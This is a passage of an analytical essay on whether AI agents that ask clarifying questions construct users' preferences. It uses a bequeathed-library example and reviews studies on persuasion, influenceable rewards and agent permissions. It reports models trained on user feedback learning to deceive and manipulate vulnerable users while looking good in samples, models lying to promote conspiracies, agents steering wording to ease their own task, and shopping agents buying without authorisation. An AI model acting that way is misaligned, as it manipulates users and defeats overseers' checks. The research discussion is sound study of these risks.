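Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, provide some support for that answer. They had an AI talk to people about conspiracy theories they believed, and varied one feature of the conversation at a time. They told one group of 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and the conversations still reduced belief about as well. The conversations reduced belief noticeably less when the AI was told to persuade without facts or arguments. So the effect seems to have come from reasons that people could see and were willing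 to accept, and it survived at least a general warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief intervention gave some protection, which suggests that preparation can help people resist.

But openness doesn't guarantee good reasons. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models, which were allowed to lie, could move people substantially in either direction. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than did those who heard the case against it, and came away trusting AI more. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

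A person who has been misled can therefore feel well informed, stand by the result and point to the argument that convinced them. The endorsement view already covers this, because it holds that lies invalidate consent. A theory based on covertness can perhaps cover it too, on the grounds that a lie works only while it stays hidden. Neither gives much guidance on an argument that is accurate and open but one-sided, such as the agent's remark about families who like to pass books on.

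These experiments concern opinions and beliefs, and wants may behave differently. Evidence can't refute Maria's preference for donating the way it can refute a conspiracy theory. She may therefore be easier to influence, because she can check her answer only against her own reactions.

Velez and colleagues are somewhat reassured that chatbots can't force anyone to sit through an argument, since people who don't want to discuss economic policy can talk about something else. This is less reassuring for an agent's questions, because Maria has to deal with the question about the books if she wants the job done, so she will probably read whatever the agent has put next to it.

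### Questions that aren't meant to persuade

Discussing a subject with an agent can change what someone thinks of it, even if the agent stays neutral. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people held spoken conversations with an AI that pushed them one way, pushed them the other way, or gave no direction. All three versions, including the one that gave no direction, shifted opinions compared with a control group.

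The order of the options can also affect what people choose. Wu describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position, and they explained their choice by citing differences that didn't exist. Wu also cites research in which small changes in wording or layout shifted the preferences of people comparing AI responses.

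Maria might do the same in the neutral conversation if she is close to indifferent. The agent shuffles selling, donating and keeping, she picks whichever comes last, and she sincerely explains that her father would have liked it. Shuffling stops the company from steering its users towards one option overall, but order can still affect a single answer. Strictly, her explanation would fail the disclosure test, but acting on her answer would not obviously wrong anyone. The shoppers had no reason to give the stockings back when they learned why they had picked them, and Maria has little reason to change her answer if she really is indifferent.

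Yang's experiment is more troubling, because it tested the kind of question a careful agent asks. When the assistant questioned the cancellation in neutral terms, without mentioning the earlier conversation, only 55% of people sent the letter, compared with 88% when it obeyed. Merely offering a choice between hearing its view and going ahead lowered the figure to 61%. Every letter people sent was the one they had asked for.

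Perhaps the question made people think again, and some found that they weren't sure. This would be a benefit if they had decided carelessly. But only the assistant that obeyed had a letter ready to send, so people who were asked a question had to repeat their instruction if they wanted to go ahead. Some may have given up, leaving their investment in place although they had told the assistant to end it.

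An agent that asks Maria to confirm the donation may likewise end up keeping the books for her, because they stay in their boxes until she answers. Yang recommends saving such pauses for decisions serious enough to justify them. Giving away a library is hard to undo, so this decision probably qualifies. The agent could make it easier for Maria to answer by having the collection ready to book and showing her own word next to it, so that she can send or stop the van with one reply. Yang didn't test this kind of confirmation.

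## Whether construction defeats intent alignment or moves its target

If a question can change what a person wants, an AI can get better at giving people what they want either by learning to serve their wants well or by learning to ask questions that produce wants that are easy to serve. A waiter would be doing the second if he talked most of his customers into the soup because it was already hot, then brought them what they ordered. Christiano's definition requires an aligned AI to try to do what its principal wants, and critics can object that an AI could satisfy this definition in the second way.

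### Two wordings and a cost of 0.01

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Maria's agent can ask about the books in two ways. With wording W1, she says "donate" with probability 0.7 and "sell" with probability 0.3. Wording W2 reverses these probabilities. She endorses whatever she says, and the agent carries it out. The agent scores 1 if it does what she wants and 0 if it doesn't.

Both wordings score 1, because Maria always gets what she says she wants. Now suppose that selling takes slightly more work, which costs the agent 0.01:

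- W1 scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.997.
- W2 scores 1 − 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.993.

An agent trained to maximise this score would use W1. If a million heirs used the agent, W1 would lead to 700,000 donations and W2 to 300,000, so a difference as small as an extra web form would redirect 400,000 libraries. This could happen even if nobody at the company favoured donation. The score doesn't penalise stronger steering, so a third wording that made 99% of people say "donate" would score 0.9999 and beat both.

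A defender of intent alignment could reply that this agent is trying to ensure that Maria gets what she wants, which it can also do by changing what she wants, and that this differs from trying to do what she wants. This reply works against an agent that talks Maria out of a settled wish to sell, but not against one that picks W1, because Maria has no wish about the books until the agent asks, and the definition doesn't specify which want to bring about.

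*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a slower version of this, in which a system's own objectives become part of what its users want over a long period of use, rather than after one message, as could happen with Maria.

### When an AI can change the standard that judges it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat the problem formally. Researchers often model an AI's task as a Markov decision process, in which the AI acts, the world moves from one state to the next, and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too:

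$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This gives the probability of the next state of the world, $s_{t+1}$, and the person's next state of mind, $\theta_{t+1}$, given the current ones and the AI's action $a_t$. The state of mind includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function, so a person may score the same action differently before and after the AI influences them.

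In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, and by his original standards the first one scores -100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new standards each later one scores 100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, it gets the highest total over three or more steps by converting him.

The original Bob would want the AI never to show him such material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob would want the AI always to show it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this normatively ambiguous, because no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

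They compare eight ways to define what the AI should maximise:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early wants or push people away from them |
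| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Can still reward influence, and makes the AI less capable |
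| Privileged reward | A single standard that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the standard |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have, each of which must rate the AI's conduct at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Serving someone's initial wants could lead them to stop wanting those things. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the AI keeps him writing because his earlier self would have approved.

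None of the eight determines how Maria's agent should ask. Her initial judgment doesn't help, because she had no view about the books. W1 and W2 are equally good by her final judgment, apart from the agent's cost. The constrained objective would probably stop the agent from asking, since any question might give her a want she wouldn't otherwise have formed. ParetoUD similarly bars the agent from selling or donating the books if some question could have produced a Maria who wanted to keep them and would rather the agent had done nothing.

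Myopia looks more promising. An agent that ignores later consequences when it chooses its words has no reason to prefer W1. But short-sighted systems influence people in other ways. Clickbait, for instance, gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, and YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations partly to avoid it.

Long horizons create a different problem, because they can give an AI more reason to change what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified setting in which the AI can permanently switch a person from one reward function to another. If the changed person gives higher scores on average than the AI could ever get from the unchanged one, then over a long enough period the switch raises the AI's total score, however much it lowers the score at first. An assistant that Maria keeps for ten years therefore has more to gain from changing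 her tastes than one she hires to clear some shelves.

The mathematics also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. The same numbers would fit a story in which the influence seems welcome, such as one where Bob dreads his first swimming lessons but is later glad that the AI pressed him to go. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either be so cautious that they risk favouring inaction, or judge for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a general theory of how.

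### What happens when approval is the score

Later experiments suggest that the incentive is real. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A random sample of conversations would therefore probably show mostly good conduct. Real people may react differently from simulated ones, but the study shows that training can produce this behaviour without a designer intending it.

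Clarifying questions can affect approval even without any intent to manipulate. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing earbuds or arranging a trip to New York. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. In two of each person's three tasks, its plan broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, someone who needed a smart lock fitted within a week might say they would install it themselves, then get a plan for self-installation with a two-week delivery.

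People who had answered questions felt better understood and checked the plans less. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a plan, compared with 81 for the others. They accepted 60% of plans unchanged (compared with 46%) and 52% of the faulty plans (compared with 39%). They were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the plan they had answered a question about (60%) than in a part they hadn't (43%).

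Some of the extra approval was reasonable, because the plans used people's answers and so suited them better, but that doesn't excuse the two-week delivery. The illustration with the two wordings assumed that Maria would endorse whatever followed from her answer. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that being asked helps lead people to endorse the result, so a high approval rate is weak evidence that an agent asked well or did what people needed.

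### From the answer to the way of asking

Intent alignment may still have a target even if all this is true. If Maria's answer depends on how the agent asks, matching its actions to her answer isn't enough. But developers can also hold the agent to standards for asking, and an agent that picks W1 to save itself work would violate them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a target of roughly this kind. They argue that a general-purpose AI should be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant, and that society should settle what this ideal involves. When someone faces a hard choice, a good assistant helps them make an informed decision, doesn't pretend to know which option is better, and stays neutral between the options. It leaves room for the person's values to change, but doesn't manipulate the person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that matching preferences can be good enough for narrow tasks,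 such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost. Maria's hesitation suggests that clearing a father's bookshelves isn't one of these tasks, although it might look like one at first.

They also point out that AI training already relies on standards like these. The people who compare AI responses for developers usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it. Developers could also ask them whether a question is fair. Showing them several wordings together would help, because a slant that is easy to miss in one wording is much easier to see beside another.

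An assistant that is neutral between selling and donating can't choose the wording based on its own costs. Without those costs, W1 and W2 tie at 1 again, so the assistant needs another way to choose. If it picked one at random for each user, a million heirs would make about 500,000 donations. This would remove the company's overall bias, but every user would still get a slanted question. A new question that gives the case for each option would be better.

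The new question doesn't have to split people evenly. If most heirs are short of space and don't need the money, a fair question might lead 90% of them to donate. So the percentage alone can't show whether a question is fair. And if selling has a drawback for Maria, such as a week's delay, the agent should tell her, because that is a reason for her to consider.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose that alignment should govern how people's preferences develop while they use AI. Their model resembles Carroll and colleagues', but it has a separate term for how the AI presents things:

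$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim \mathbb{P}(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world, $\theta$ the person's preferences, $b$ their beliefs and $a$ the AI's action. The added term $m$ covers how the AI presents information, frames options and asks for input. In Maria's case, giving the books to charity is part of $a$, and the choice between W1 and W2 is part of $m$. Kanwal and Tran want designers and institutions to be responsible for $m$. But they also want AI systems to consider the effects of presentation when they plan, which again gives an AI a reason to choose whichever wording makes its task easiest, so their proposal depends on the limits they set.

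The AI should meet five conditions. It should avoid creating conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper values, act in ways the person will still endorse at the end of the period, and avoid making their factual errors worse. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. It should also not shift their preferences too far or too fast compared with how those preferences would have developed under a different, baseline policy.

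W1 and W2 could both meet the first three limits. Maria has no deeper values that bear on the books, she endorses either result, and both wordings may be accurate. Keeping her options open is a reason to delay the van, but not to prefer one wording. Only the limit on shifting her preferences can distinguish the two wordings, and how it applies to each depends on the baseline.

To see this, count wanting to donate as 1 and wanting to sell as 0. Maria's expected preference is then 0.7 under W1 and 0.3 under W2. Suppose the agent may shift it by no more than 0.3:

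| Baseline | Shift under W1 | Shift under W2 | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question that splits people evenly (0.5) | 0.2 | 0.2 | Both |
| The question her sister would ask (0.7) | 0 | 0.4 | W1 only |

If the baseline is no conversation, Maria has no preference to compare. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the right baseline depends on the setting, and suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline in education. They criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing, and they accept that their own limits are also normative choices.

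They also change the target by having their AI try, within these limits, to improve the person's "true experienced well-being", which it has to estimate. If it judged that Maria would be happier having donated the books, it would have a reason to use W1. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant would stay neutral, which better protects her right to decide.

### Wishes about being asked

Perhaps Maria could set the standards herself by telling the agent how she wants it to ask. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model captures people's preferences about influence only indirectly, and suggest that a better one would let people evaluate changes to their own preferences.

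But Maria may have no view about this until the agent raises it. If it asks "Shall I keep this quick and suggest the usual choice?", a busy person will often say yes. If it asks "Would you like to hear the case for each option first?", the same person may also say yes. The first answer seems to allow W1, and the second seems to rule it out. An agent that wants to save 0.01 could therefore steer Maria one step earlier, by choosing which of these questions to ask. Asking her how to phrase that question would only repeat the problem.

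People's actual wishes about being asked often don't settle much either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each type of action, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first, or never do it.

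The users who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decisions until the agent was about to act. When the agent did ask, they often said yes. The agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond the requests, and a user had approved 133 of them. These users blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who had set no rules and approved each action separately.

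Yan treats the approved actions as failures of protection. A defender of the endorsement view could reply that most were no longer overreach when the agent acted, because the user had just permitted them. Whether that reply is right depends on why people said yes. Some may have liked the agent's idea, and others may have clicked through because nothing of their own was at stake. In either case, a standing wish to be asked doesn't ensure that the person will think about the question when it comes.

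The regress is a serious problem only if every rule about questioning has to come from Maria's own wishes, but our duties to people don't all come from their wishes. A doctor's duty not to mislead a patient exists before the patient has any opinion about it. The patient can decline to hear the details, but the doctor has to offer that choice honestly. Similarly, an agent could ask fairly by default unless Maria told it to do otherwise, and it would also have to ask fairly about changing that default. This would stop the regress at the first step, but someone other than Maria would have to write the default and decide what "fairly" means.

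### Does moral philosophy come back?

Part of the appeal of intent alignment is that developers don't have to work out what is good for people. If they need a theory of fair questioning, they may have to do the moral philosophy they hoped to avoid.

There is a good case that they have. Bob's conversion and his swimming lessons could have the same mathematical structure, so telling them apart takes a judgment about which changes are good for people or which methods respect them. Enoch doubts that anyone can define manipulation without moral judgments. Kanwal and Tran's limits need a baseline, and the choice of baseline decided whether W2 was acceptable. People also disagree about what fair questioning requires. Some would expect the agent to remind Maria that her brother might want the books, while others would call that pressure. If society doesn't settle these philosophical questions, the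 company that writes the prompts will.

The opposing case starts from the premise that a rule about how an AI asks questions requires few assumptions about how to live. A lawyer can explain a client's options without knowing which will make the client happier. People with very different moral theories can agree that an agent shouldn't lie, hide a fee or choose its words to save itself work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on this kind of agreement. They doubt that anyone knows how to build an AI that does whatever it morally ought to do, and argue that standards for a particular role are easier to specify. A company can also test whether its agent follows some of these rules, for example by checking whether the agent's wording changes when one answer becomes less work to carry out.

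The second case is stronger for decisions like Maria's. Her agent needs some ethics of how to ask questions, but not a theory of what people should do with their fathers' books. Intent alignment already depends on ethics, since the idea that an AI should defer to its principal is a moral view. The first case gets stronger as an AI's influence grows. A chatbot that someone confides in every night for years may affect what kind of person they become, and rules about neutral wording are little help in judging whether it is doing them good. Kanwal and Tran suggest stricter requirements for systems with more influence, which seems right.

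### How far people let a shopping agent go

Companies are already building agents that spend people's money, so the difference between evidence and permission now matters in practice. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, studied when an agent may buy something without checking first. They wrote 270 cases about buying clothes and booking hotels, based on real shoppers' reviews. Each case included a shopper's history and request, the available information about an item, its price, the return policy and whether it was running out. Fifteen people, who gave 1,110 answers in all, imagined being the shopper and chose the most they would let an agent do: not buy, confirm first, or buy automatically.

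In the most favourable cases, the item suited the shopper, the information settled their known worries, the price was normal, and they could return it. Respondents still withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers, and in 33 of those 37 they asked the agent to confirm first. So people often want an agent to check with them before buying something they would probably like.

The sixteen AI models in the study were much more likely to buy. They bought 89% of the items they had identified as a poor match for the shopper's taste. They were more careful when information about the item was missing or conflicting, but in 60% of the purchases they made in those cases, the model had noted the problem.

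The shopper's standing instruction made a large difference. In the most favourable cases, the models bought 34% of the time when told to buy only if certain and otherwise ask, and 97% of the time when told to just buy the best match. Shimizu and colleagues compared the models with the same human answers under every instruction. This may exaggerate overreach under the looser instructions, because someone who writes "just buy the best match" has arguably permitted more than someone who hasn't.

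The fifteen people disagreed a good deal, but with 30 to 40 of one person's own answers, a simple statistical model could predict when that person would allow an automatic purchase, with a median score of 0.79 out of 1. This was better than the best of 80 combinations of model and instruction. The predictions didn't transfer from clothes to hotels. Learning how freely Maria lets an agent buy shoes may therefore do little to predict what she would let it do with her father's library.

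Maria could let the agent act on predictions like these, as people let a long-serving assistant do, but she has to give that permission herself. Shimizu and colleagues turned each person's answers into a short list of rules for the agent, such as confirming before any purchase that the shopper can't return. All sixteen models then made fewer unauthorised purchases. A company could show Maria a list like this before using it, so that she could accept or correct it.

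The answers that train such a system may be constructed too. Few people have a settled view on whether software may buy them a hoodie, and Shimizu and colleagues didn't ask anyone about the same case twice. They correctly argue that random answers would have been hard to predict, but slanted questions can also produce very predictable answers. If forty questions all made buying sound normal, a system would learn Maria's reaction to that wording along with her own caution, and would treat both as her own views.

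### What an authorisation check can verify

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that no check just before an agent acts can verify that the action is what the user intended. A system can verify that a payment stays under a limit and confirm this afterwards, but it can only estimate whether the payment is what the user wanted. Intent has no formal definition, and nobody can observe the user's mind to check the estimate later. A user who doesn't complain may only have tolerated the result.

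Bhatia and Neuman therefore object to the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard and Google released in 2026, but not to its engineering. The standard uses cryptography to tie a purchase to limits such as the amount, the merchant and the time. Its name could suggest that it also proves the purchase was what the person meant. Bhatia and Neuman want systems to report separately whether an action follows the rules and how confident they are that it matches the user's intent.

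The confidence figure is hard to use because someone has to decide how high it must be before the agent acts, and there is no record of true intentions to test that threshold against. The agent will do things people didn't want if the threshold is too low, and if it is too high, the agent will keep interrupting people, who learn to approve without reading. Bhatia and Neuman would set the threshold mainly by whether anyone can undo the action, much as some ethicists want stronger evidence of competence for riskier medical decisions. By that standard, the agent could sort Maria's books on a fairly confident guess but would need to be much more confident before sending them away.

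The figure can also mislead other organizations. Suppose Maria's agent tells the charity's booking agent that it is 90% confident she wants to donate. The charity can't see the conversation behind the number, so it can't tell whether she thought carefully or answered a slanted question. Bhatia and Neuman think passing on such a number is worse than passing on nothing if the receiving system simply trusts it. Sending the whole conversation would let the charity check, but would expose what Maria said in private.

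Constructed answers strengthen Bhatia and Neuman's argument in one respect. In their account, the user's intention is hidden in the user's mind, but Maria may have had no intention before the agent asked. If so, even a perfect mind-reader would have had nothing to verify.

Permission is easier to check, because giving it usually involves doing something others can observe. A system can't verify what Maria wanted, but it can verify that she typed "donate" in reply to a particular question, which options it showed her and in what order, and whether it disclosed any fee. These facts don't prove that the question was fair, since nobody can measure a warm tone as exactly as a payment. But Maria, or someone acting for her, can use them to challenge the question.
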